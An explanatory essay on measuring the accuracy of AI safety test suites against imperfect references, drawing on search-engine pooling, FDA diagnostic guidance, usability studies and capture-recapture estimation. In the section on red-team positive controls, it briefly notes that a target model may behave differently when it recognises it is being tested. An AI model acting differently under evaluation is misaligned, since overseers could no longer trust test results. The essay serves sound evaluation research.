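Matching the items would show how far two suites agree, but not whether either is right. To measure one suite's accuracy, an auditor has to treat the other as a reference and count its flags as the correct answers. The two containments are then the precision and recall of the suite being measured, but these names are accurate only if the reference meets several conditions.

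### What a reference needs

- **Its flags are real failures.** If some are false alarms, a new suite loses marks for correctly leaving them out.
- **It misses few failures.** A new suite's real discoveries otherwise look like mistakes.
- **It covers the same target.** Both suites have to test the same model for the same kinds of failure under the same threat model. A hacking suite can't show whether a flag for fraud is correct.
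- **Its accuracy doesn't depend on the suite it will score.** Two suites that share a judge, for example, will tend to confirm each other's errors.

Few AI benchmarks, if any, have passed such checks. Desai and colleagues point out that when someone compares a new benchmark with an older one, the older one may itself be invalid.

### Scoring against an incomplete reference

Suppose a model has 100 real failures. The reference suite, R, finds 60 of them, and a new suite, S, finds 80. Neither raises false alarms. S is equally likely to find a failure whether or not R finds it, so they find 48 failures in common.

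S's recall against R is 48/60, or 0.80, which matches its true recall because R's 60 failures act as a random sample of the 100. But S's precision against R is 48/80, or 0.60, when its true precision is 1.00, because the score counts the other 32 flags as errors when they are real failures that R missed.

The 0.60 is R's recall. R finds 60% of all failures, so it also confirms 60% of the real failures that S finds. In general, if the two suites find real failures independently and share no false alarms, S's measured precision is its true precision multiplied by R's recall. S may therefore score low because R misses many real failures.

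Suites often find the same easy failures, which breaks the assumption of independence. If R and S share 58 failures instead of 48, S's measured recall rises to 58/60, or 0.97, although S still finds only 80 of the 100. R's list is not a fair sample, because it consists mostly of failures that S was likely to find.

False alarms in the reference instead lower S's recall. If R also raises 20 false alarms that S does not, R's list grows to 80 and S's recall falls to 48/80, or 0.60.

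| Reference | Shared flags | S's measured recall | S's measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 real failures | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 60 failures, found independently of S | 48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60 failures, mostly easy ones | 58 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 60 failures, found independently of S, and 20 false alarms | 48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last case, both of S's scores would improve if it repeated R's mistakes. If S used the same judge and raised the same 20 false flags, the suites would share 68 flags. S's recall would rise to 0.85 and its measured precision to 0.68, but its true precision would fall from 1.00 to 0.80.

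A suite that found all 100 failures with no false alarms would have a precision of only 0.60 against R's 60 failures, whereas an exact copy of R would score 1.00 on every measure. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes the same argument about search engines. Scores are measured "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe", so no system can outscore the key, and a system that finds something the key lacks loses marks for it.

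Soboroff also notes that the two lists can swap roles. If we make S the reference, R has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60. The arithmetic works in both directions, so we can't use it to decide which suite should be the reference.

An incomplete reference can even rank suites in the wrong order. Suppose another suite finds 50 real failures, all among R's 60. Its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.83, so it beats S on both measures despite finding 30 fewer failures.

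### Search engines and pooling

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked with incomplete answer keys for decades. Many use collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. Nobody can read a million documents for every search topic, so TREC uses pooling. Each participating system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. The organisers merge the top documents from every list, often the first 100, into one pool, and an assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, judges whether each document in it is relevant. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, although nobody has checked them.

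Justin Zobel showed in 1998 that pools miss many relevant documents. To measure how much this affects a system that didn't contribute to the pool, he took each system in turn, removed the relevant documents that only it had found, and scored it again. On two TREC collections, the scores changed by only 0.5% and 2.2% on average.

But *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other group's system had found. Without them, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202. The collection had over a million documents, and those containing words from the topic's title filled much of the pool. This system built its queries from documents that people had judged relevant in an older collection, which probably helped it find relevant documents with different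 wording.

A pool of safety suites that all start from the same well-known jailbreaks could have a similar gap, and a suite with a new kind of attack would then look worse than it is. Zobel's test might not reveal this. Buckley and colleagues warn that the test can't detect bias when the systems in the pool are too alike.

Voorhees concludes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that bias is much worse than incompleteness, and that a small, fair set of judgments is better than a larger one that may be biased. Our example fits this conclusion, since R's 60 failures gave the correct recall for S when they were a fair sample, but the wrong recall when they were mostly easy failures.

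### When assessors disagree

Even within the pool, the reference depends on who judged the documents. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this changes which search systems rank highest. For one collection, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents for each of 48 topics. Their Jaccard overlap with the original assessor was only 0.42 and 0.49.

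However, the rankings of 33 systems hardly changed from one assessor to another. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between different assessors' rankings, so about 3% of pairs of systems swapped places. A strict assessor probably lowers every system's score by a similar amount, and averaging over many topics evens out the other differences.

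The same paper shows that the true overlap was lower than these figures suggest, and estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool. The sample included about 91% of the documents that the original assessor had judged relevant, but only 14% of the others. It therefore left out most of the documents that only a second assessor would have called relevant. An auditor who rechecks mainly the reference suite's flags would overestimate agreement in the same way.

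We can use the paper's estimates to score one assessor against another. The original assessor called 8.2% of the pool relevant, the first additional assessor called 9.0% relevant, and both called the same 4.2% relevant. Against the original judgments, the additional assessor, who was trained, would have a recall of about 0.51 and a precision of about 0.47. A safety suite with similar scores against a human reference might be no worse than a second human.

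Stable rankings give an auditor some reason to trust comparisons of many suites across many models. They don't justify reading a recall of 0.80 as the share of real failures that a suite finds, since Voorhees regards the scores as meaningful only for comparing systems. This support is weaker for red teams, because most of the evidence covers automatic search systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes that rankings may be less stable when people do much of the searching. In one legal search exercise, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores considerably.

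A reference can also become less reliable over time. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's study on a popular collection from 2019, with two new assessors for each topic. The overlap was only 0.15, but the rankings were again stable, with a tau of 0.897. But some systems fell sharply under the new judgments, especially some based on commercial language models or trained to imitate them.

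Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, and from this estimated that about 0.81 is a reasonable upper limit on the collection's main measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80, and a higher score might only mean that a system has learned the original assessors' habits. Developers who tune a new safety suite until it reproduces a public reference would face the same problem. The suite's recall would keep rising, but that would not show that it finds more failures in general.

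### Medical tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed this problem for diagnostic tests, which are used to determine whether a patient has a condition. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is not legally binding, recommends which terms to use when reporting results. Developers may report a test's *sensitivity* and *specificity* if they compared it with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with the condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

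If there is no reference standard, the FDA suggests constructing one where possible. An expert panel can set the criteria, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. If constructing a standard isn't possible, developers should use the formulas for sensitivity and specificity but call the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*. They should also publish the two-by-two table, describe the comparison method, and give confidence intervals.

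For suites A and B from the earlier example, the positive percent agreement of A with B is 30/200, or 15%. If the candidate pool holds 1,000 behaviours, the negative percent agreement is 790/800, or 99%. The positive percent agreement of B with A is 75%. The guidance warns readers that the two directions can differ, because "agreement" sounds symmetric. It also warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that a disagreement doesn't show that the new test is wrong.

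Safety auditors could adopt the same convention by reporting containments for any pair of suites, and using the terms precision and recall only when they have shown that one suite is accurate enough to be a reference. This would take no extra work, and readers would be less likely to mistake S's 32 discoveries for false alarms.

*Discrepant resolution*, in which researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree, is a particular focus of the FDA's guidance. An earlier draft described this practice as inadequate on its own for judging a test against an imperfect standard, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*.

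Suppose R and S share a judge and both raise the same 68 flags, 20 of them false. R alone raises another 12 flags and S alone another 32, all correct. An auditor who checks only these 44 disagreements will find no false flags and conclude that S has a precision of 1.00. Its true precision is 0.80, because 20 of its 100 flags are false. The FDA describes a better design, which checks every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If the auditor also checked a random half of the 68 shared flags, about ten would turn out to be false.

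### Usability tests

Usability researchers long used tests with real users as the standard for judging cheaper methods, such as having an expert inspect the design. A problem that an inspector reported but that hadn't come up in the user test could count as a false alarm. But someone has to watch the users and decide what counts as a problem, and *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) found that the results depend greatly on who does this.

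Four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions and together found 93 problems. All four found 20% of these, while 46% appeared on only one evaluator's list. For severe problems, the figures were 41% and 22%.

From these percentages, we can estimate that each evaluator found between 48% and 57% of the problems on average, since two or three evaluators must have found the remaining 34%. If one evaluator's list were the reference, a method that found all 93 problems would have a precision of about 0.5. The average evaluator found 65% to 74% of the severe problems, so a reference restricted to those would be more complete.

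Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between any two evaluators using the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. They call it "highly questionable" to treat a user test with one evaluator as an authoritative list of problems, and recommend using several evaluators. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* describes the effect as now well established, though the findings were controversial at first. It gives an expected agreement of about 17% when little is the same between evaluators.

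Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers match problem descriptions, as we saw earlier. But the four evaluators in the 1998 study watched the same recordings, while two red teams usually see different responses because they send different prompts. One red team's findings are therefore likely to be an even less complete reference.

### When the reference finds nothing

If S flags a failure and R doesn't, the auditor needs to know how likely R was to catch it. Kaur's figures for clean results help us work out how much R's clean result should count against S.

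Suppose R has 520 prompts of the relevant kind, and before looking at R's results, the auditor thinks S's flag is equally likely to be right or wrong. The flag is wrong if the failure never occurs on such prompts.

| Rate of the failure, if real | Chance that R misses it | Chance that S is right, given R's clean result | Prompts needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 299 |
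| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 49% | 29,956 |

R's result is nearly conclusive for a failure that occurs on 1 in 100 prompts, but almost uninformative for one that occurs on 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few to meet the 5% standard for failures that occur on 1 in 1,000.

R may be less reliable than the table suggests, even for common failures. If its 520 prompts are split equally among 13 kinds of failure, each kind gets only 40, and R would miss a failure with a rate of 1 in 100 about 67% of the time. Similar prompts also provide less information than independent ones. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of 25 whose results have a correlation of 0.1. The 520 prompts are then worth roughly 153 independent ones, and if all of them test for the same 1-in-100 failure, the chance of missing it rises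 from 0.5% to about 21%.

A skilled red team can provide much better evidence with far fewer trials. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign finds a harmful response in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds none therefore lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence that a failure's rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign found a harmful response in 85% of acceptable models, finding none would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

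To use a red team this way, the auditor has to measure how often it succeeds. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers detect the capability. The red team may also succeed more often on the control than on the real target, particularly if the target behaves differently when it recognises a test.

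Flags are easier to verify than clean results. If R flags a model for giving usable instructions for an attack, someone can confirm that the model is capable of this by reproducing the response, but no number of clean runs can show that a model is incapable of it. An auditor should therefore take it seriously when S misses a failure that R found and someone has reproduced, but shouldn't call one of S's extra flags an error until someone has checked it.

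### Candidates in AI safety

**Expert red-teaming** is good at finding real failures, provided someone reproduces them. Its lists of failures are probably far from complete, because the findings depend on the instructions, the time available and the testers. An auditor can use these lists to check whether a new suite catches known failures, but generally not to decide which of the suite's other flags are wrong.

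Government testing helps make evaluation independent of developers. Kaur argues that developers have reasons to want good results, and that outside evaluation addresses this conflict of interest, which no improvement in method can remove. But independence doesn't make a test accurate or complete. A success on UK AISI's hacking suite shows that a model can solve the task, while five failed attempts are weak evidence that it never could. In the joint exercise by government testing bodies, the judge models often disagreed with the human annotators.

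Kaur finds that existing programmes, including UK AISI's, do more to test whether safe behaviour extends beyond familiar prompts than to ensure large enough samples or a realistic mix of prompts. Regulators could still decide to treat a government suite as the reference. The FDA acknowledges that what counts as a reference standard in medicine depends on opinion and practice in the field. Using a government suite would give everyone a common standard, but scoring another suite against it would still understate that suite's precision wherever the government suite missed real failures.

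**Confirmed incidents** are real by definition, and they happened in actual use. This matters because benchmark prompts can be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that, on one measure, benchmark prompts were three times as similar to each other as to the queries. (The queries were mostly ordinary ones, so real attacks could be closer to the benchmarks.)

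A list of incidents can't cover harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody reported, and it often describes older models. It can therefore help measure recall but not precision. A short list gives only a rough estimate. For example, if a suite covers 16 of 20 incidents, its recall is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.92. The incidents should date from after the suite's release, because developers often base tests on earlier incidents.

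**Pooled and adjudicated findings** come closest to meeting all the conditions. The auditor merges the flags from several suites, and experts decide which are real. The experts should agree on the criteria beforehand and not know which suite raised which flag. This takes more work than combining the lists. NIST's *Judgment Sets ("Qrels")* lists four ways to combine several judges' verdicts: adjudication, a strict majority, everything that any judge accepts, and only what all of them accept. It treats adjudication as the gold standard.

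We can see how much adjudication adds in the version of our example where R raises 20 false flags of its own, so that R and S raise 80 flags each.

| Reference | Size | S's precision | S's recall | R's precision | R's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that both raise | 48 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Flags that either raises | 112 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Flags that experts confirm | 92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
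| All real failures | 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first two references can't show which suite is better, because any two suites with the same number of flags will tie. Adjudication shows that S is better on both measures, but it still overstates both suites' recall because its list omits the eight failures that neither suite found.

Using a majority vote among three or more suites in place of experts favours suites that resemble the others. Soboroff and two colleagues found a similar bias in 2001, when they replaced human relevance judgments with a random selection of documents from TREC's pools. The best search systems scored like the worst, because the selection favoured documents that many systems had retrieved, while the best systems found documents that the others missed. Desai and colleagues compare each benchmark with all the others on the same concept, which avoids relying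 on a single doubtful one. This is a good way to spot unusual benchmarks, but an unusual benchmark could be the only one that is right.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by using a different list for each score. To measure S's precision, experts can check S's flags, or a random sample of them, without a reference suite. To measure its recall, the auditor can use only the confirmed failures that other suites found. In the example, experts would confirm all 80 of S's flags, and S would catch 48 of R's 60 real failures. The precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.80 are both correct, although the recall still depends on R having found its failures independently of S.

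## When is it right to weight the two suites unequally?

An auditor might have several reasons to treat two suites differently. The auditor might want to know whether one suite can replace the other, or one suite might be an accepted reference. Missed failures might do more harm than false alarms. Or one suite's findings might be a representative sample of all the model's failures, so that the share the other suite also finds estimates how many of the model's failures that other suite catches overall. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and some call for a calculation other than a weighted index.

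### Can one suite replace the other?

Suppose a developer who runs suites A and B wants to stop paying for A. B finds 30 of A's 40 failures, so dropping A would lose ten. The developer needs the containment of A in B, which is 75% and gives no weight to the 170 other failures B finds, since the developer will have those either way. If they had weight, each failure B found that A missed would make B look like a worse replacement.

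This use of containment doesn't depend on either suite being right. If some of A's flags are false alarms, the developer loses less by dropping A, but B still reproduces 75% of A's flags. A developer who could drop either suite also needs to know the share of B's flags that A reproduces, which is only 15%.

The argument fails if the overlap won't last. Suppose the 30 shared flags all come from published jailbreaks that both suites use, and A's other ten come from attacks invented for A. Once the developer fixes the published jailbreaks, A still flags ten failures and B flags none of them, so the containment falls from 75% to 0%. It would be safer to compare the suites on several models, including some with newer defences, before dropping one.

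### Scoring against an accepted reference

Weighting missed failures and extra flags unequally requires a specific reason, such as a known flaw in the reference suite. Agreement on which suite is the reference isn't enough, because if that suite were complete and correct, both would be errors and equal weights would be a reasonable default.

The most likely flaw is that the reference is incomplete. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can lower the measured precision of AI agents that search software for bugs. It tested ten models on 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025. The reference was the 2,457 bugs in that code that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. None of the models had a precision above 8.1%.

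Most of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of findings that matched nothing in the reference. A person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that neither judged inconclusive. Paina and colleagues estimate that a tool finding exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would still have a precision of only 26% to 47%.

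Extra flags should count for little when the reference is incomplete. But if they count for nothing, the score is just recall, and a suite can raise its recall by flagging more. Across the models in *PROBE*, recall correlated at 0.94 with the number of findings. An incomplete reference therefore justifies a low weight on extra flags only if something else discourages flagging everything, such as a limit on the number of flags or an expert check of a sample.

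Changing the weights also can't correct a reference that contains the wrong mix of failures, because the weight β applies equally to every missed bug. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% and 18%. An agent that is good at finding arithmetic mistakes will therefore have a lower recall against the maintainers' list than against a list with more arithmetic mistakes.

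### When missed failures cost more than false alarms

Suppose a reference set contains 100 failures. Suite X flags 50 failures, all in the reference set. Suite Y flags 200, of which 90 are in the reference set. X misses 50 of the reference failures and flags nothing outside the set, while Y misses 10 and flags 110 outside it.

| Weight on extra flags (α) | Weight on missed failures (β) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
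| 1 (Jaccard) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

As with the narrow and broad suites earlier, the ranking depends on the weights. If the weights add up to 1, the order flips when β is about 0.58, where a missed failure counts 1.375 times as much as an extra flag. An auditor who picks 0.6 instead of 0.5 for β therefore reverses the ranking.

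Small changes in the weights can also change which model scores higher in real results. In *PROBE*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a recall of 15.2% and a precision of 8.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest tested effort, had 20.8% and 6.7%. DeepSeek has the higher F1 score, 10.5% against 10.2%. We calculate from these figures that Sol moves ahead once the weight on missed bugs exceeds about 0.59. The scores leave out the price of the runs, which was $73 for DeepSeek and $1,185 for Sol.

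An auditor can reasonably base the weights on the consequences of each kind of error, provided they estimate those consequences before seeing the results. A false alarm takes time to read and check. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) counts the findings in each report because a developer has to read them all. A missed failure may reach users, and the harm depends on what happens then.

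Kaur bases the amount of evidence a regulator should demand on how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe release would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evidence has to lower those odds by a factor of ten, and if it would be a hundred times as bad, by a factor of a hundred. For a harm that appears on 1 in 100 prompts in an unsafe model and 1 in 200 in an acceptable one, lowering the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 prompts without a harmful answer, and lowering them by a factor of a hundred takes 915.

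The auditor can't use that ratio directly as β/α, because it concerns the release of a whole model, and a single missed flag rarely determines whether a model is safe. The auditor instead needs the average loss from one missed failure and from one false alarm.

Even when we know how much harm each kind of error does, the Tversky index can be higher for the suite whose errors do more harm. Suppose a missed failure does 2 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. X's 50 missed failures do 100 units of harm, while Y's 10 missed failures and 110 false alarms do 130. But weights in the same proportion (α = 1/3, β = 2/3) give Y the higher score, 0.68 against 0.60.

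The index and the total cost rank the suites differently because the index uses the cost of errors per shared flag, which is 2 units for X (100/50) and 1.44 for Y (130/90). Y has the lower total cost only if a missed failure costs more than 2.75 times as much as a false alarm, which is twice the ratio at which the index ranking changes. Someone who knows the costs should compare the totals instead of using the index.

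These calculations assume that Y's extra flags are all false alarms. If 84% of them were real, as in the *PROBE* sample, Y would have about 18 false alarms and would have found 92 more failures that X missed, raising X's missed failures from 50 to 142. Y's errors would then be less harmful overall unless a false alarm were over seven times as bad as a missed failure. Checking a sample of the extra flags can therefore matter far more than choosing between 0.5 and 0.6.

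### When one suite's findings are a representative sample

Suppose suite A is equally likely to find any of the model's failures, whether or not B finds it. A's 40 flags are then a fair sample of all the failures. B finds 75% of this sample, so we can estimate that B finds about 75% of all the failures.

We can also estimate how many failures there are. If B's 200 flags make up 75% of the total, the total is 200/0.75, or about 267. In general:

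estimated total = (A's flags × B's flags) / shared flags = 40 × 200 / 30 ≈ 267

A and B flag 210 different failures between them. If they detect failures independently, about 57 more have escaped both, which makes a total of about 267. We saw earlier that chance alone would explain the overlap in a pool of that size. The two calculations match because both assume independence, but here the pool contains only real failures.

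Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula from the two-by-two table. If the suites are independent, the odds that B finds a failure are the same whether or not A found it, so the number that neither found must be 10 × 170 / 30, or about 57.

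Under the same assumption, A's estimated coverage is 40/267, or 15%, which equals the containment of B in A. Each containment therefore estimates one suite's coverage, and the argument doesn't justify intermediate weights such as 0.8 and 0.2.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the basic method:

- **The population stays the same.** For safety suites, this means that both test the same version of the model.
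- **Every member is equally likely to be caught.** Some failures are much easier to find than others, so this is rarely true of both suites. It is enough for one suite to meet the condition, if its findings don't depend on the other's.
- **The two lists are independent.** Finding a failure with A must not make B more or less likely to find it.
- **Nobody misidentifies anything.** If the auditor overlooks five of the 30 matches, the estimated total rises from 267 to 320.

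The surest way to get a representative sample is to draw one at random. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had a recurrence. It combines validated recurrence reports with a staff review of medical records for a random sample of 200 patients. Choosing those patients at random makes the two sources independent, even if the reports are unrepresentative.

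An auditor could do something similar by having experts test a random 15% of a defined pool of requests. Suppose they find 40 failures, 10 of which B missed. If the experts catch every failure in their sample, those 10 represent about 67 failures in the whole pool (10/0.15). Adding B's 200 gives 267 again. The experts should also have found about 15% of B's flags, and a very different share would suggest the sample wasn't random.

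Red teams do nearly the opposite of random sampling, since they look for a model's weakest spots. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) warns that without a random sample, it can be very hard to know whether two sources are even roughly independent.

### What happens when the suites are not independent

Suppose a model has 100 hacking failures and 100 fraud failures, and suites A and B each find 100 of the 200, so each has a true coverage of 50%. The table shows the coverage we would estimate if the suites were independent within each type of failure but concentrated on different types.

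| What the suites find | Shared flags | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find 80 hacking and 20 fraud failures | 68 | 147 | 68% |
| Both find 50 of each | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| A finds 80 hacking and 20 fraud failures, B the reverse | 32 | 313 | 32% |

When both suites concentrate on hacking, they overlap so much that the estimated total is too low and their estimated coverage is too high. When they target different areas, they overlap less, which makes the estimated total too high and their estimated coverage too low.

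*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes a similar example in which two lists of people cover different regions. The remedy is to assume independence only within each group. If we estimate hacking and fraud separately here, we get 100 of each in every row. This works only if the auditor knows which differences between failures matter.

Shared prompts have the same effect as a shared focus on hacking. Suppose ten of the 30 flags that A and B share come from prompts that both suites copied from one public collection. Without these, A has 30 flags, B has 190 and they share 20, so the estimated total is 285. Adding the ten back makes it 295, and B's estimated coverage falls from 75% to 68%.

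A shared judge creates extra agreement because it raises the same false alarms and overlooks the same harmful answers in both suites. With a shared taxonomy, neither suite tests for failures outside the listed categories, so the estimate omits them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to samples from language models, describes a similar limit. Its estimates cover only what its own sampling process has not yet drawn, and another process might find more.

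It is probably more common for safety suites to overlap too much than too little. Kaur concludes that AdvBench and HarmBench draw on a narrow and partly redundant range of attack prompts. In *PROBE*, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, even within the same type of bug. The other agents reported a similar mix of bug types. An estimate based on two agents' lists would therefore probably be much too low.

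You can't tell from two suites alone whether they are independent, because the evidence would be in the empty cell of the table. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states that checking the dependence between two sources requires at least one more. It also reports a suspected dependence between hospital records and other disease registers, because the doctors who code hospital diagnoses often also notify the other registers.

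An auditor with only two suites can still see how much the answer depends on the assumption by varying the odds ratio, as *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does for two lists from human rights work. For A and B, an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of B finding a failure are twice as high if A found it as if A didn't. The number of failures that both suites missed is 57 times this ratio.

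| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Estimated total | B's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 238 | 84% |
| 1 (independent) | 57 | 267 | 75% |
| 2 | 113 | 323 | 62% |
| 4 | 227 | 437 | 46% |

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Given the earlier interval of 0.60 to 0.86 for the containment of A in B, the total could be anywhere from about 233 to 334 even if the suites are independent. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compares two automatic searches that flagged 49 and 56 markets in a sample of 2,000 and shared 30. This gave an estimated total of 91, with an interval from 78 to 104, but the paper uses the estimate only as a diagnostic because dependence between the searches would make it too low. The estimated 57 failures that A and B both missed are likewise usually a rough minimum, unless the suites deliberately target different areas.

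### Capture-recapture in software inspection

Software engineers have tried this method on a very similar problem. Several inspectors independently read the same document or code, and the engineers use the overlap between the inspectors' lists of defects to estimate how many defects they all missed. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) traces the method's use in this field to 1992.

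El-Emam and Laitenberger tested the method with two inspectors, the closest case to two suites. They simulated 48 settings, with 1,000 inspections in each and 30 defects in every document. The best version was Chapman's, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end to correct for small samples. Its median estimate was too low in 47 settings and exactly right in the other. For A and B, it gives 41 × 201 / 31 − 1, or about 265.

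Hard-to-find defects were one cause. When both inspectors were skilled and all the defects were easy, the median estimate was correct. It was 27% too low when a third of the defects were hard and 53% too low when two thirds were. The inspectors tended to find the same easy defects, so they appeared to have found nearly everything. The estimates were also far too low when the inspectors found very few of the same defects, even where independence held.

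Studies with real inspectors found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) add in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* that occasional extreme errors make any single estimate hard to trust.

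An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's example, a company reinspects a document if the inspectors seem to have found less than 57% of its defects. The inspectors find 20 of the 30 actual defects, or 67%. If the method estimates only 24 defects, they seem to have found 83%, but the document passes either way. In the simulations, Chapman's version led to better decisions overall than never reinspecting.

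An auditor could set a similar threshold for suites. If B must cover at least 60% of all failures, it passes unless its odds ratio with A exceeds about 2.2. The auditor then only has to decide whether the suites are more dependent than that, as they might well be if they share prompts and a judge.

The number of undiscovered failures also doesn't show how often users will encounter them. Fifty-seven failures could all be very rare, or one could affect thousands of people a day. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The developer tests the system on inputs drawn at random from expected use, updates the limit after each test and stops when it is low enough. The method's guarantee accounts for this repeated checking.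 The method needs a rule for deciding when a failure is new, and a sample that either represents real use or can be corrected for how it differs. It doesn't need a second suite, so it may be more useful for a release decision than any overlap score.

### Weighting failures by severity

Auditors often care more about how serious a failure is than about which suite found it. Suppose eight of A's 40 flags are severe, and B finds two of the severe ones and 28 of the other 32. The ordinary containment is still 75%, although B misses six of the eight severe failures.

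If a severe failure counts five times as much as an ordinary one, the shared flags add up to 38 and all of A's flags to 72, so the containment falls to 0.53. If it counts 20 times as much, the containment is 0.35. Any exact weight is hard to defend, and readers can't tell from 0.53 that B missed six severe failures. Reporting that B finds two of A's eight severe failures is clearer and requires only a definition of "severe".

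Severity weights make more sense when someone has to rank many suites and a severity scale already exists. The people who rate severity should not know which suite found each failure, or they might rate their preferred suite's failures as more severe. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the distribution of severity separately from the false-positive rate, the coverage of threat categories and the share of failures that testers could reproduce.

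### Learning the weights from examples

An auditor could collect pairs of suites that experts have labelled similar or dissimilar and have a program find the weights that best reproduce the labels, instead of choosing the weights directly. *Learning Tversky Similarity* (2020) did this for images. One of its two datasets describes 4,340 images by 64 attributes, such as whether they contain a saddle or a snout. Two images counted as similar if they belonged to the same class.

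These labels are symmetric, since if one picture belongs to the same class as another, the reverse is also true. The study therefore kept α and β equal and did not test whether a program can learn unequal values. The program did learn a separate weight for each attribute, which would be the equivalent of severity weights, but this improved the results only slightly over weighting all attributes equally.

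For safety suites, the labels would need a direction, such as "B is an acceptable replacement for A". Ten suites give only 90 ordered pairs, and each suite appears in 18 of them, so the examples are far from independent. Because the direction of the asymmetry depends only on which suite flags more, the program might learn little except whether the experts prefer suites that flag more.

Labels based on outcomes would be better than labels based on impressions. An auditor could record whether developers who dropped one suite later encountered failures that suite would have caught. Weights learned from these records would reflect the consequences of dropping a suite. Until someone collects them, learned weights would mostly repeat the experts' existing preferences.

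### The case for a single symmetric score

The best argument for the Jaccard index is that it leaves nothing to choose once the lists and the matching rule are settled. Anyone who compares the same two lists gets the same number, whichever suite comes first. With adjustable weights, Y's developer could set β at 0.6, X's developer could set it at 0.5, and both could claim to have the better suite.

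Equal weights are also appropriate when neither suite is a reference and nobody has to replace or buy anything, such as when sorting a large collection of suites into similar groups. Unequal weights would add complexity without helping the organisation answer any question it has.

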